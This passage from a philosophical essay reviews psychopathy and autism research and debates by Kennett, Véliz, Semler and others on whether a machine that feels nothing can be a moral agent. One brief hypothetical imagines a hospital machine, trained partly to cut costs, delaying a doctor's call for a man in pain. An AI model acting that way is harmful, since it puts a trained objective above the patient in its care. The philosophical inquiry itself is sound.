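The non-psychopathic men distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, much as children do. The psychopathic men mostly didn't, and they seldom mentioned that anyone had been hurt. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a breach of the rules that a teacher could permit. But they treated talking in class like hitting, and said both would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. He suspected that they wanted to convince the staff that they had learned the rules and were fit for release.

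Blair's explanation begins with a small child hitting another child, who cries. The crying upsets the first child, who stops. After this has happened many times, the mere thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, even if a teacher allows it. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so it seems wrong only because of the rule. A child who isn't upset by crying will learn that adults forbid both hitting and talking in class, but won't see any deeper difference between them.

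This plausibly explains how most people come to see hitting as more than a breach of the rules, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning this. The machine on the ward could check whether an act would hurt someone and classify it correctly without being upset by anyone's tears. Blair's result is therefore a bigger problem for the view that people can learn morality by reasoning alone than for the view that a machine can.

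The study was also small for one so influential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers have used the distinction to argue about questions ranging from the nature of moral judgement to whether psychopaths are responsible for their actions. Carter notes that a follow-up with more participants had similar results, but didn't remove the suspicion that the psychopathic men were trying to make a good impression.

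### Larger and better tests

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to get around this problem. They gave 109 prisoners a list of wrong acts, told them how many were moral wrongs, and asked them to pick those out, so prisoners could no longer look good by calling everything equally wrong. This time, prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some psychopathic traits did make a difference, as did intelligence. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

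The new format had its own drawback, because it revealed to the prisoners that there was a difference to look for. Someone might sort the acts correctly when asked but never think about the difference in ordinary life.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser instead used moral dilemmas to compare 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. Each man considered 21 dilemmas in which he could harm someone, usually to help more people. In some he would do it at a distance, such as by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and in others with his own hands, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were less willing to cause harm with their own hands, and answers did not differ significantly between groups. The psychopathic men's stress hormones had barely risen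 in a separate stress test, so their emotional responses did seem weak.

The title goes further than the evidence. With only 14 psychopathic men, Cima and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference. The psychopathic men were on average more willing to cause harm in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where doing it with their own hands would help others, but the answers varied too much to draw a conclusion from this. The researchers also asked the men "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right. They separately asked how important it was to keep promises and not to steal, and found no significant difference there either.

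In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Their main analysis covered dilemmas and Kohlberg's kind of moral reasoning, but not Blair's task. They also pooled six studies of how much people care about different moral concerns, such as preventing harm.

| Measure | Average correlation with psychopathy |
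|---|---|
| Unusual moral judgement, overall | 0.14 |
| Willingness to sacrifice someone in dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Less advanced reasoning on Kohlberg-type tests | 0.10 |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.14 therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences in moral judgement, and even the correlation for harm accounts for only about 7%. The correlation for Kohlberg-type reasoning was not statistically significant. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so the true relationship may be weaker still.

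These numbers make it hard to believe that psychopathic people are blind to morality. But most samples in the main analysis were students or members of the public, few of whom would be extremely psychopathic. Marshall and colleagues also had to count a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual judgement, though many utilitarians would consider the sacrifice right.

Another weakness of sacrificial dilemmas is that people can give the same answer for very different reasons. One person might push the man off the footbridge because she cares so much about the five people on the track, and another because killing doesn't bother him. A newer method, the CNI model, separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general reluctance to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research using this method, in which psychopathic traits are most reliably associated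 with weaker sensitivity to norms. In one experiment, some participants were asked what they found acceptable themselves and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people with strong psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

Abigail Marsh, who scanned the kidney donors' brains, has suggested another reason for the mixed results. Most studies ask about physical harm, which anyone can learn to condemn, but psychopathic people may have particular trouble with other people's fear. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 volunteers how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". Volunteers with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable, with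 a correlation of 0.35. Their general concern about harm was hardly related to these traits.

Cardinale and Marsh also recall a psychopathic sex offender who said in an interview that he knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he hadn't found fear unpleasant himself. This is close to Véliz's worry that a machine could know that a man was afraid without knowing what fear is like. If Véliz and Marsh are right, someone or something with only that knowledge doesn't appreciate how bad fear is for the person feeling it. The samples were small, though, and mostly made up of young people around one university, so they are weak evidence about severe psychopathy.

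### Whether the knowledge gets used

If psychopathic people can usually tell right from wrong, their problem may lie in how they choose to act. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked French students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others, and whether they would do it themselves. Psychopathic traits affected what the students said they would do, but not what they thought acceptable. This fits the nurse who sells the morphine even though he knows he shouldn't. However, the choices were hypothetical, and probably few of the students were psychopathic.

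Psychopathic people may also reach the same moral judgments through a different mental process. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 male prisoners while they looked at scenes of people hurting or helping one another. The men with high psychopathy scores judged whether the actions were wrong as accurately as the rest. But their amygdala responded less, and its activity was less closely linked to activity in several other regions involved in emotion and attention. The question was easy, so equal accuracy doesn't show that both processes would work in harder cases.

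One such harder case is a real hospital ward, where nobody prompts a nurse to consider how a patient feels. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) review evidence that people with strong psychopathic traits take another person's perspective about as well as other people when a task tells them to, but considerably worse when it doesn't. Their own experiment with 60 German offenders didn't confirm a single simple pattern, because different psychopathic traits had different effects. But if the earlier evidence is right, a psychopathic nurse could pass an exam on patients' feelings and then walk past a frightened patient because it didn't occur to the nurse to consider how the patient felt.

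Psychopathic people may not be fully able to read minds even when asked to. Song, Jones and colleagues' *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse at working out what others think and feel. So psychopathy isn't simply a lack of empathy in people who otherwise reason well.

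### What a psychopathy score measures

Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy in offenders with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An interviewer scores 20 traits and behaviours from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40, and researchers often count anyone who scores 30 or more as psychopathic. "Lack of empathy" is only one of the 20, and it belongs to a group of four emotional traits with lack of remorse, shallow feelings and failure to accept responsibility. A man could score 0 on all four and still get 32 points by scoring 2 on each of the other 16, which include charm, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency. Such a man would be unusual, but two people with the same score can differ greatly in how much they feel for others.

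The checklist also counts a criminal record towards the diagnosis, so people with high scores would be expected to have committed more crimes. Because researchers usually look for psychopathic people in prisons, they are unlikely to meet anyone who feels little for others but treats them decently. Carter mentions the psychologist Kevin Dutton's finding that many surgeons score highly on tests for psychopathic traits. A surgeon may do patients a great deal of good without being upset by cutting them open.

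Carter also reports the philosopher Heidi Maibom's objection that tests of empathy depend heavily on what people say about themselves. Psychopathic people tend to lie, and they feel less fear than most people, which could by itself explain some of their behaviour. In 2014 David Vachon and colleagues pooled studies of empathy and aggression in general and found a correlation of only about −0.11. The correlation should be much stronger if lack of empathy were the main reason people attack one another.

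Some critics doubt the diagnosis itself. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argues that decades of research have failed to confirm what most people believe about psychopaths, including that they are exceptionally dangerous, untreatable and without a conscience. He thinks courts and prisons have relied on the diagnosis far more than the evidence warrants. Many researchers already treat psychopathy as a set of traits that everyone has to some degree, and they can accept much of this criticism. It is a bigger problem for philosophers who use "the psychopath" as an example of a rational person without moral feeling, because even if such people exist, a high score on a psychopathy test doesn't identify them.

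### Kennett's argument from autism

The Australian philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathic people with autistic people in a 2002 article, "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency". Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality in People Who Are Diagnosed With Mild* *Forms of Autism*, set out her argument and the debate that followed. It goes roughly like this:

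1. If empathy were what makes people moral agents, then people who seriously lacked it would not be moral agents.
2. Both psychopathic and autistic people lack empathy in some way.
3. Psychopathic people are indifferent to other people's rights and needs, but autistic people are often conscientious and anxious to do the right thing.
4. Something other than empathy must therefore explain the difference.

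Kennett attributed the moral difference between autistic and psychopathic people to a concern to act for good reasons, much like Kant's respect for the moral law. Autistic people could have this concern even if other people's feelings baffled them. Psychopathic people lacked it, and she noted that they also ignore reasons in their own affairs, for example by wrecking a long-term plan on a whim. On this view, psychopathic people reason badly as well as lacking empathy, so they aren't evidence against the idea that morality comes from reason.

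Kennett's best-known example is Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer and activist. Sinclair once saw someone sobbing, had to work out what to do, and decided to touch her. From then on Sinclair had a rule that people who are crying need someone to touch them for comfort. Most people would have reached out without thinking, but Kennett saw Sinclair as lacking that intuition and doing the right thing by reasoning instead.

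### What made Sinclair want to help

The philosopher Mara Bollard reads the same story the opposite way. In her view, Sinclair was moved by the other person's despair and needed a rule only to decide what to do about it. Sinclair's reasoning explains why Sinclair touched her instead of, say, offering her a sandwich, but it doesn't explain why Sinclair wanted to do anything. The story as Kennett tells it fits both readings, so we can't use it to choose between them.

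Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett in 2008. She agreed that empathy probably isn't the main source of autistic people's morality, but she denied that reason is, because reasons have to matter to someone before he will act on them. McGeer thought that many autistic people have a strong emotional need for order, which can develop into a concern for rules and for whether people keep them. She distinguished this from moral concern for other people's wellbeing and for people's places in a social order. All three kinds of concern involve feeling, and people may differ in which they depend on most.

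If McGeer is right, an agent can be moral without much empathy but must care about something. This would count against the sufficiency claim but give little support to the equivalence claim, because someone can be devoted to order without loving anybody. Kennett's supporters can still question why a concern for good reasons should count as a feeling. Hume and Kant would have disagreed in the same way about the philanthropist who keeps helping after he stops feeling sympathy.

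Coelho and colleagues analysed autobiographies by ten autistic writers. All ten described compassion for people who were suffering, and being moved to help by what someone else felt, without first consulting a rule. One of them, Gunilla Gerland, worked in an institution where only she understood what an old woman with dementia wanted, because she paid such close attention to the woman's body language.

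The writers followed rules, but often not the universal kind that Kennett's argument seemed to require. As a girl, Donna Williams got a serious lecture for writing graffiti on Parliament House. She agreed never to do it again, and ten minutes later an adult caught her writing different graffiti on a school wall. She had thought the ban covered only what she had done the first time, so she wasn't being defiant. Many of the writers also treated rules mainly as ways to get along in a confusing world. Coelho and colleagues conclude that feeling, rather than respect for universal rules, drives these people's moral behaviour.

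That is good evidence against the idea that autistic people are natural Kantians. But Williams misjudged how far a rule extended, which a person can do while being determined to do whatever reason requires. Coelho and colleagues also chose books that discussed subjects such as empathy and rules, and eight of the ten writers were women. Most had grown up without a diagnosis, so some of their rules may have been ways of coping with people who didn't understand them.

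### What research on autism has changed

Kennett's argument uses "empathy" loosely, as most people did at the time. Autism mainly affects cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people are thinking, and has much less effect on caring about them. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what other people were thinking, but said they would feel as bad about hurting someone as other boys did. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about hurting them. Blair had found in 1996 that autistic children who struggled to understand other people's beliefs still distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class.

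Some emotional differences that researchers used to attribute to autism seem to be due to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Emma Kinnaird and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about half of autistic people have it, compared with about one in twenty other people. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone else was in pain and found that weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself. An autistic person without alexithymia may therefore share other people's pain as much as a non-autistic person does.

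Autistic and non-autistic people also misunderstand each other, which the autistic sociologist Damian Milton called the "double empathy problem" in 2012. He argued that non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people too, though this isn't considered a disorder. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, and more of it was lost when autistic and non-autistic people alternated than when everyone in the chain belonged to the same group. A larger study by the same team, published in 2025, did not find this difference. Milton's general point doesn't depend on the story experiment, but it is less certain how much being in the same group improves communication.

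These findings undermine the second step of Kennett's argument. Psychopathic people tend to lack concern for others, while autistic people tend to have difficulty understanding others, so their deficits differ. The contrast between them now looks more like evidence that concern matters. Some people may still be moral because of reason rather than concern. Autistic people with severe alexithymia would be a better test of this than autistic people in general, though even they may feel concern they can't name.

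The comparison does show that a person can be thoroughly good without much skill at cognitive empathy. Someone who can't tell from a patient's face whether he is frightened can ask him, as long as she cares about the answer.

### From psychopathic people to machines

The machine on the ward can tell what the man feels but feels nothing for him, which is the popular picture of a psychopath and roughly the reverse of autism. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has warned against building "psychopathic robots", but the similarity to a psychopath is a poor guide to how the machine would behave.

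The psychopathic nurse steals morphine because he wants money. He may also be bored, enjoy deceiving his colleagues, or resent a patient who complains. Concern for others helps restrain such desires in most people, but not in him. A machine may have no such desires to restrain. If it reliably acts on its conclusions, it could treat the man well every night without feeling anything for him. In that case, studies of psychopathic people make empathy look more necessary for machines than it is.

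Machines can acquire something that works like a selfish desire, though, even if nobody designs them to be greedy. Suppose the hospital has trained its machine to keep costs down as well as to look after patients. The machine might put off phoning the doctor about a man in pain because a visit would be expensive. An empathetic nurse under the same pressure might feel too sorry for the man to delay the call, but the machine would need some other safeguard.

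The comparison can also make machines look safer than they are. Psychopathic people's emotions are weak in some respects but not absent. They dislike physical pain, they can usually be angry or pleased, and most of them grew up among people who praised and punished them. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the psychopathic men may have judged the dilemmas normally because they still had enough emotion, or the right kind. The men's answers therefore don't show that an agent with no emotions could judge as well. Other people can also influence a psychopathic person through his self-interest. The nurse may leave the morphine alone if he expects the pharmacist to count the vials, but a machine that doesn't mind losing its job, or anything else, has no such reason to behave.

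A machine without selfish desires might also have no desire to help. Hume would say that it would then have no reason to raise the dose. Kennett would say that a concern to act on good reasons could be enough. Evidence from psychopathic and autistic people cannot settle this, because none of them has had to act on reasons without ever having felt anything.

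## Whether a machine that feels nothing can be a moral agent, 2004 to today

No known person has acted on reasons without ever having felt anything, so philosophers have had to imagine what such an agent would be like. They disagree about whether it could reason soundly about right and wrong. They also disagree about whether, in following its own conclusions, it would be acting for moral reasons or just running a program that someone else was responsible for.

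### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set the least demanding standard in 2004. They wanted to discuss the good and harm that machines do without first settling whether machines have mental states, and they called this approach "mind-less morality". On their account, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: it and its surroundings act on each other, so that it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
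- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state, for example by learning from experience.

An agent is a moral agent if it can do something that causes moral good or evil.

Suppose the morphine pump on the hospice ward slows when a patient's breathing slows, runs its own checks overnight, and learns from each patient how quickly to adjust the dose. It then meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency. Because a wrong dose can hurt someone, it is also a moral agent in their sense, even though it has no concept of a patient.

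Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. To a nurse who sees only the doses, the pump appears to change its own rules. An engineer who reads the code may see one fixed procedure taking in new numbers, and at that level the pump isn't adaptable. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller objected in 2008 that Floridi and Sanders still had to say at which level anything counts as moral.

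Floridi and Sanders call the pump "accountable" for a bad dose, meaning only that it caused the harm. They say it would also need the right intentions to be responsible, but that people could still censure it by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting its software. Véliz replies that morality is about evaluating conduct, so identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise or blame. If a moral agent has to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, she is right that the pump isn't one. Floridi and Sanders have shown that machines can do moral harm without minds, which matters to hospitals, but that isn't enough to support the sufficiency claim.

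The third of James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, the explicit ethical agent, comes closest to the sufficiency claim because it works out what to do by ethical reasoning. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, imagine a toaster of this kind, which turns on a warning light when it is hot because it has worked out that it ought to warn you. This toaster could still do very little. Formosa and colleagues think a machine might be a moral agent, in a limited sense, only if it could reason this way about a wide range of new situations.

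Moor's fourth kind, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness and free will. The sufficiency claim implies that the third kind is enough, as long as it reasons well.

### A machine that applies Kant's test

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, the philosopher Thomas Powers (2006) considered how a machine might reason from Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims that we could also will as laws for everyone. A maxim is the principle behind an action, including its circumstances and purpose. The test looks suitable for a computer because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the maxim.

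One of Kant's own examples is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it, knowing that he can't. A machine could test his maxim in four steps:

1. Form. Put the maxim in a standard form with circumstances, an action and a purpose: "When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money."
2. Universalise. Replace "I" with "everyone": whenever people need money, they falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money.
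3. Check for contradiction. Add the relevant facts, such as that lenders want their money back and learn from experience. If everyone in need made false promises, lenders would stop believing them and nobody could get money this way. The universal law would defeat the purpose stated in the first step.
4. Classify. The maxim fails, so the action is forbidden. If it had passed, the action would be permissible, or obligatory if the maxim of not doing it failed.

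The contradiction in the third step is what Christine Korsgaard calls a "practical contradiction", rather than a strictly logical one like a square circle. As *The Categorical Imperator* explains, you would will the action as a means to your purpose while also willing a world in which it no longer served that purpose.

The machine on the ward could use the same test to decide whether to calm a dying man by telling him that he will recover. If nurses always said this to dying patients, it would calm nobody, so the machine, which feels nothing for the man, correctly concludes that it mustn't say it.

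Powers considered three views of how the test works. On the first, the machine checks only for consistency, by making straightforward deductions from facts. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The false-promise maxim doesn't obviously contradict itself until the machine has some facts about lenders.

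The second view therefore adds commonsense reasoning that logicians call nonmonotonic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, you can reasonably conclude that a bird flies until you learn that it is a penguin. On the third view, moral deliberation is like revising one's beliefs, so the machine would try to make a new maxim cohere with those it had already accepted.

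### Where the test breaks

A false promise passes the test if the machine describes it narrowly enough. Suppose the maxim is "When I need money on the first Tuesday in March, and the lender is called Ebenezer, I will falsely promise to repay him". Even if everyone adopted it, so few loans would go unpaid that lenders would trust borrowers as much as before. A description can also be too broad. "I will break a promise when something else matters more to me" covers both a man who cheats his creditors and one who misses a lunch to drive his neighbour to hospital.

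One response is to test the maxim the agent is really acting on. The swindler would cheat Ebenezer on a Wednesday too, so the day isn't part of his maxim. This helps more with people, whose purposes usually exist before anyone describes them, than with a machine that has to choose a description before it can decide what to do.

The third step also depends on which facts the machine includes. If it leaves out the fact that lenders learn from experience, it finds no contradiction. If a charity repaid every bad debt, lenders wouldn't care who was lying, so false promises would still work even if everyone made them, but making one still seems wrong. The test can also condemn innocent plans, such as shopping on Monday mornings to avoid the queues, which would be self-defeating if everyone did it.

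A machine therefore needs to know that a lender's name doesn't matter and that a neighbour's emergency does, but it can't learn this from the four steps. People who use Kant's test have the same problem and solve it with judgement acquired from experience. Véliz thinks that morality can't be reduced to rules, because it is more like knowing how to do something than knowing that something is true. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that this objection to rulebooks concerns how people program machines, not whether the machines are conscious. A machine might learn what is relevant from many cases, as a new nurse does.

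Later work has improved the formal logic more than machines' moral judgement. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program machines with Kantian principles in deontic modal logic, a formal language for what is obligatory or permitted. *Researchers build logic system to teach AI what Kant meant* (TokenFeed) describes a more recent system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It represents causes and agents, takes account of an agent's purpose, and has the machine work out what is right instead of giving it a list of duties. The researchers tried it on three cases from Kantian ethics, but such cases normally come with the maxim already stated, so they are a poor test of whether a machine could find the right maxim in a messy situation on a ward.

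### Whose rules the machine follows

Ryan Tonkens argued in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) that a machine built to follow Kant's ethics wouldn't be a Kantian moral agent. For Kant, a moral agent is autonomous, meaning it freely imposes the moral law on itself. A machine whose makers had installed the law would only be obeying them. Tonkens also thought that building a free and rational machine would violate Kant's ethics, because engineers would have made it to serve their own purposes, and Kant forbids treating such a being merely as a means.

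The second half of this dilemma is a reason not to build such a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine couldn't be a moral agent. The first half is more relevant here and doesn't depend on Kant. Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, starts with a mousetrap, which "follows" the rule of snapping shut when something presses the trigger. The trap deserves no praise for catching the mouse, because people supplied the rule.

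Hew generalises this to any machine. A machine's rules come from one or more sources, whose own rules may come from other sources, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent and those humans are responsible for what it does. The same holds for a machine that learns its own rules, because a programmer wrote the procedure by which it learns, and for a machine built by other machines, however long the chain. Otherwise people could avoid responsibility for a mousetrap by having enough robots build one another before the last one built the trap.

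The criterion must not rule out ordinary adults, or nobody would be a moral agent. Hew says that an ordinary adult is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so at least one chain keeps leading back to her without end. A machine could avoid being ruled out in the same way by rewriting the procedure it uses to rewrite itself, until nothing its makers had supplied was left. Hew thought this was beyond foreseeable technology, but that forecast may need revising because it predates AI systems that can write software well.

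It is harder to see why the loop should matter so much. A nurse didn't choose the brain she was born with, or the parents who taught her to tell the truth. If she counts as supplying her own rules, it is presumably because she can reflect on what her parents taught her and keep or reject it. She could do that without replacing every habit of thought she started with. A machine that could question its rules and change them for good reasons would resemble her in this respect, even if part of its learning procedure never changed.

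Formosa and colleagues deny that current systems can do this. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. They also argue that such systems have less real agency than a bacterium, which at least adjusts to its surroundings to survive, and they describe language models as fundamentally reactive and unable to learn from experience as it happens. That last description fits a chatbot answering one question better than it fits newer systems that carry out long tasks and change their plans when something fails. Their point about values is less dated, because changing a plan doesn't require questioning the goal.

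In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) gives another reason not to attribute every decision to the programmers. A chess program can beat its programmers, who couldn't have chosen its moves or even predicted them. The software still determines each move, but she notes that the laws of nature might determine everything humans do, and this isn't usually a reason to deny that we are agents. Her argument answers the claim that the programmers are the only agents, but it doesn't show that the machine acts for moral reasons.

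### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz thinks that what machines lack is feeling. Her argument, which she illustrates with moral zombies, goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithms are not sentient.
2. A being that isn't sentient has no experiential knowledge of pain or pleasure.
3. A being without that knowledge can't understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone, and it can't value anything.
4. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
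5. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.

Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits she can't prove the first premise, but says she can't prove that rocks aren't sentient either. The machine on the ward feels nothing by stipulation, so the first premise holds for it anyway. The second premise is true almost by definition, and most philosophers would accept the fifth.

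The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and are not a reason for the robot. Its "values" could be no more than items on a list, perhaps each with a number for how much it counts.

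The fourth premise comes from Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move us to act. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab". When we consider an act that would injure someone, we may flinch as we remember what pain is like, which gives us a motive not to do it. She thinks an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason.

Some of Véliz's other examples prove less than they seem to. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms can't wonder whether it is wrong to prey on such people, or quit and do something more ethical. But a moral zombie behaves exactly like a human, so it could resign with every outward sign of disgust. The college algorithms may fail because of their narrow design,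 so their failure doesn't show that they would need feelings to do better. The zombie on the woman's foot is a better test because it has every relevant ability except feeling.

Véliz also warns that if people blame algorithms, those who designed and used them may escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about publicly calling a machine responsible, but it isn't evidence that no machine could be responsible. A hospital could be fully to blame for a harm even if its machine was also to blame.

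### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers joining a team of engineers who want to build a moral agent. They can give their robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. The robot can still have "access consciousness", which means that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. She argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency requires.

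The first capacity is action, which on the standard philosophical view is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport when she flies to Zurich, without experiencing that belief. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a desire for one. These descriptions are plausible, but both women are conscious. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and no state of the robot could.

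The robot also needs moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Semler thinks that having a concept roughly means using it accurately and flexibly. You can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, as long as you know that it is rough and what that roughness does to wood. The robot wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could know that those who feel pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

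Semler discusses an objection from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares moral concepts to the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches could draw most of the same conclusions about colours as anyone else, but Rodogno says she would miss some connections, such as those between colours and moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why. In any case, it would be strange to say she had no concept of red at all.

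Third, the robot has to respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and adjusting decisions to fit them. In her example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the short route, and take the long one. A machine could do each of these, and would choose differently if the bystander weren't there. Humans often feel the pull of such reasons, but Semler points out that we sometimes have to decide against the stronger pull, and nobody thinks we then stop responding to reasons.

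The last capacity is moral understanding, which Semler describes using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. The machine on the ward should be able to explain why it mustn't lie to a man who asks whether he is dying, and also see that it shouldn't force the truth on a man who has asked not to hear it. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

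### What having felt pain would add

Neither Véliz nor Semler thinks that a simple program is a moral agent, or that you must have had the same experience as someone else to understand it. Véliz says that some pain or pleasure is enough, and Semler calls this the view that moral understanding needs a "kernel" of felt experience. They disagree about whether a being that had never felt anything good or bad could understand harm.

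Semler gives two arguments against the kernel view. First, ordinary experience doesn't give people as much understanding of others as the view seems to need. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't mean she understands her friend's depression, and the friend might resent being told that she does. Second, people can understand harms that they can't imagine from the inside. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but we can still see why it is wrong to hurt one.

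These examples show that having felt something bad isn't enough to understand every harm, and that we can understand a harm we haven't felt ourselves. But Mel and the people who worry about octopuses have all suffered, so the examples don't show that someone who had never felt anything bad could understand harm. Semler acknowledges this and admits that her view is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks it is up to her opponents to explain what a feeling could add to the knowledge that pain is bad.

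Véliz could answer that much of what is bad about pain is how it feels. A machine could know that people scream, beg for morphine and later describe the night as unbearable, and this would be excellent evidence that something terrible happened to them. But the machine would be like someone who has never heard music and knows only from reviews that a piece is beautiful. It would know that there was a reason to help without fully grasping the reason. Semler could reply by citing the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters about other people's pain is that they were hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly what the hurt feels like. On this view, a machine that knew this about the man on the ward would know everything it needed to decide on his dose.

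People born unable to feel physical pain are the nearest real cases, but they can't settle the dispute because they still feel fear, grief and other kinds of distress.

"Understanding" covers two things here. One is the ability to recognise harm, explain why it matters and give it the right weight. Sound moral reasoning needs this ability, and Semler makes a good case that feeling isn't necessary for it in principle. The other is direct acquaintance with how bad suffering is, which a machine that feels nothing lacks. Véliz needs to show that acting for a moral reason requires both, and the example of the zombie on the woman's foot doesn't show this. Anyone who already thinks the zombie is responding to the woman's pain can say it moved because it knew it was hurting her.

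### Whether it could want anyone to be well

The machine would also need a motive. Semler takes a desire to be whatever works with beliefs to produce action. On that view, a machine can want people to be well off without feeling anything. Semler adds that it might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because satisfying them would give it no pleasure. Véliz thinks talk of machine desires is misleading, and that when people say an AI has a "drive" to reach its goals, they mean only that it does what its designers built it to do.

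Semler supports her view by pointing out that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that everyone always acts for their own benefit. On one version, people act only to get pleasure and avoid pain. Most philosophers think we sometimes help others for their own sake, and Semler infers that moral motives needn't involve feeling. That doesn't follow, because the nurse may raise the dose for the man's sake, with no thought of her own pleasure, and still be moved by a feeling for him. Hume also rejected egoism, yet he thought that reason alone moves nobody.

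The way the supposed desire works gives Semler's view better support. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks it values warmth. Suppose a machine aims at a man's comfort and finds a new way to relieve him when the morphine runs short. It asks what he means by comfort, and it stops when he says he would rather be awake for his daughter. Its aim is connected to what it knows about him and to his wishes, much as a nurse's concern is. That looks more like wanting something for him than like a thermostat's setting. Véliz would say the machine is just a much more complicated thermostat, and more complexity would not persuade her, because she thinks what it lacks is feeling.

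The dispute over motives therefore depends partly on what valuing is. If valuing something means being disposed to protect and promote it for reasons one can explain, a machine could value a patient's comfort. If valuing requires that things can go well or badly from one's own point of view, a machine that feels nothing can't value anything. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either definition, because all the creatures we normally describe as valuing things can also feel.

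### Empathy as a condition of agency

In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) makes empathy a condition of moral agency, so she seems to agree with Véliz. Her other conditions are some kind of body that can affect the physical world, the ability to learn, and an orientation towards the good. She argues that no amount of intelligence would make a machine moral, and neither would obeying rules that break down when they conflict.

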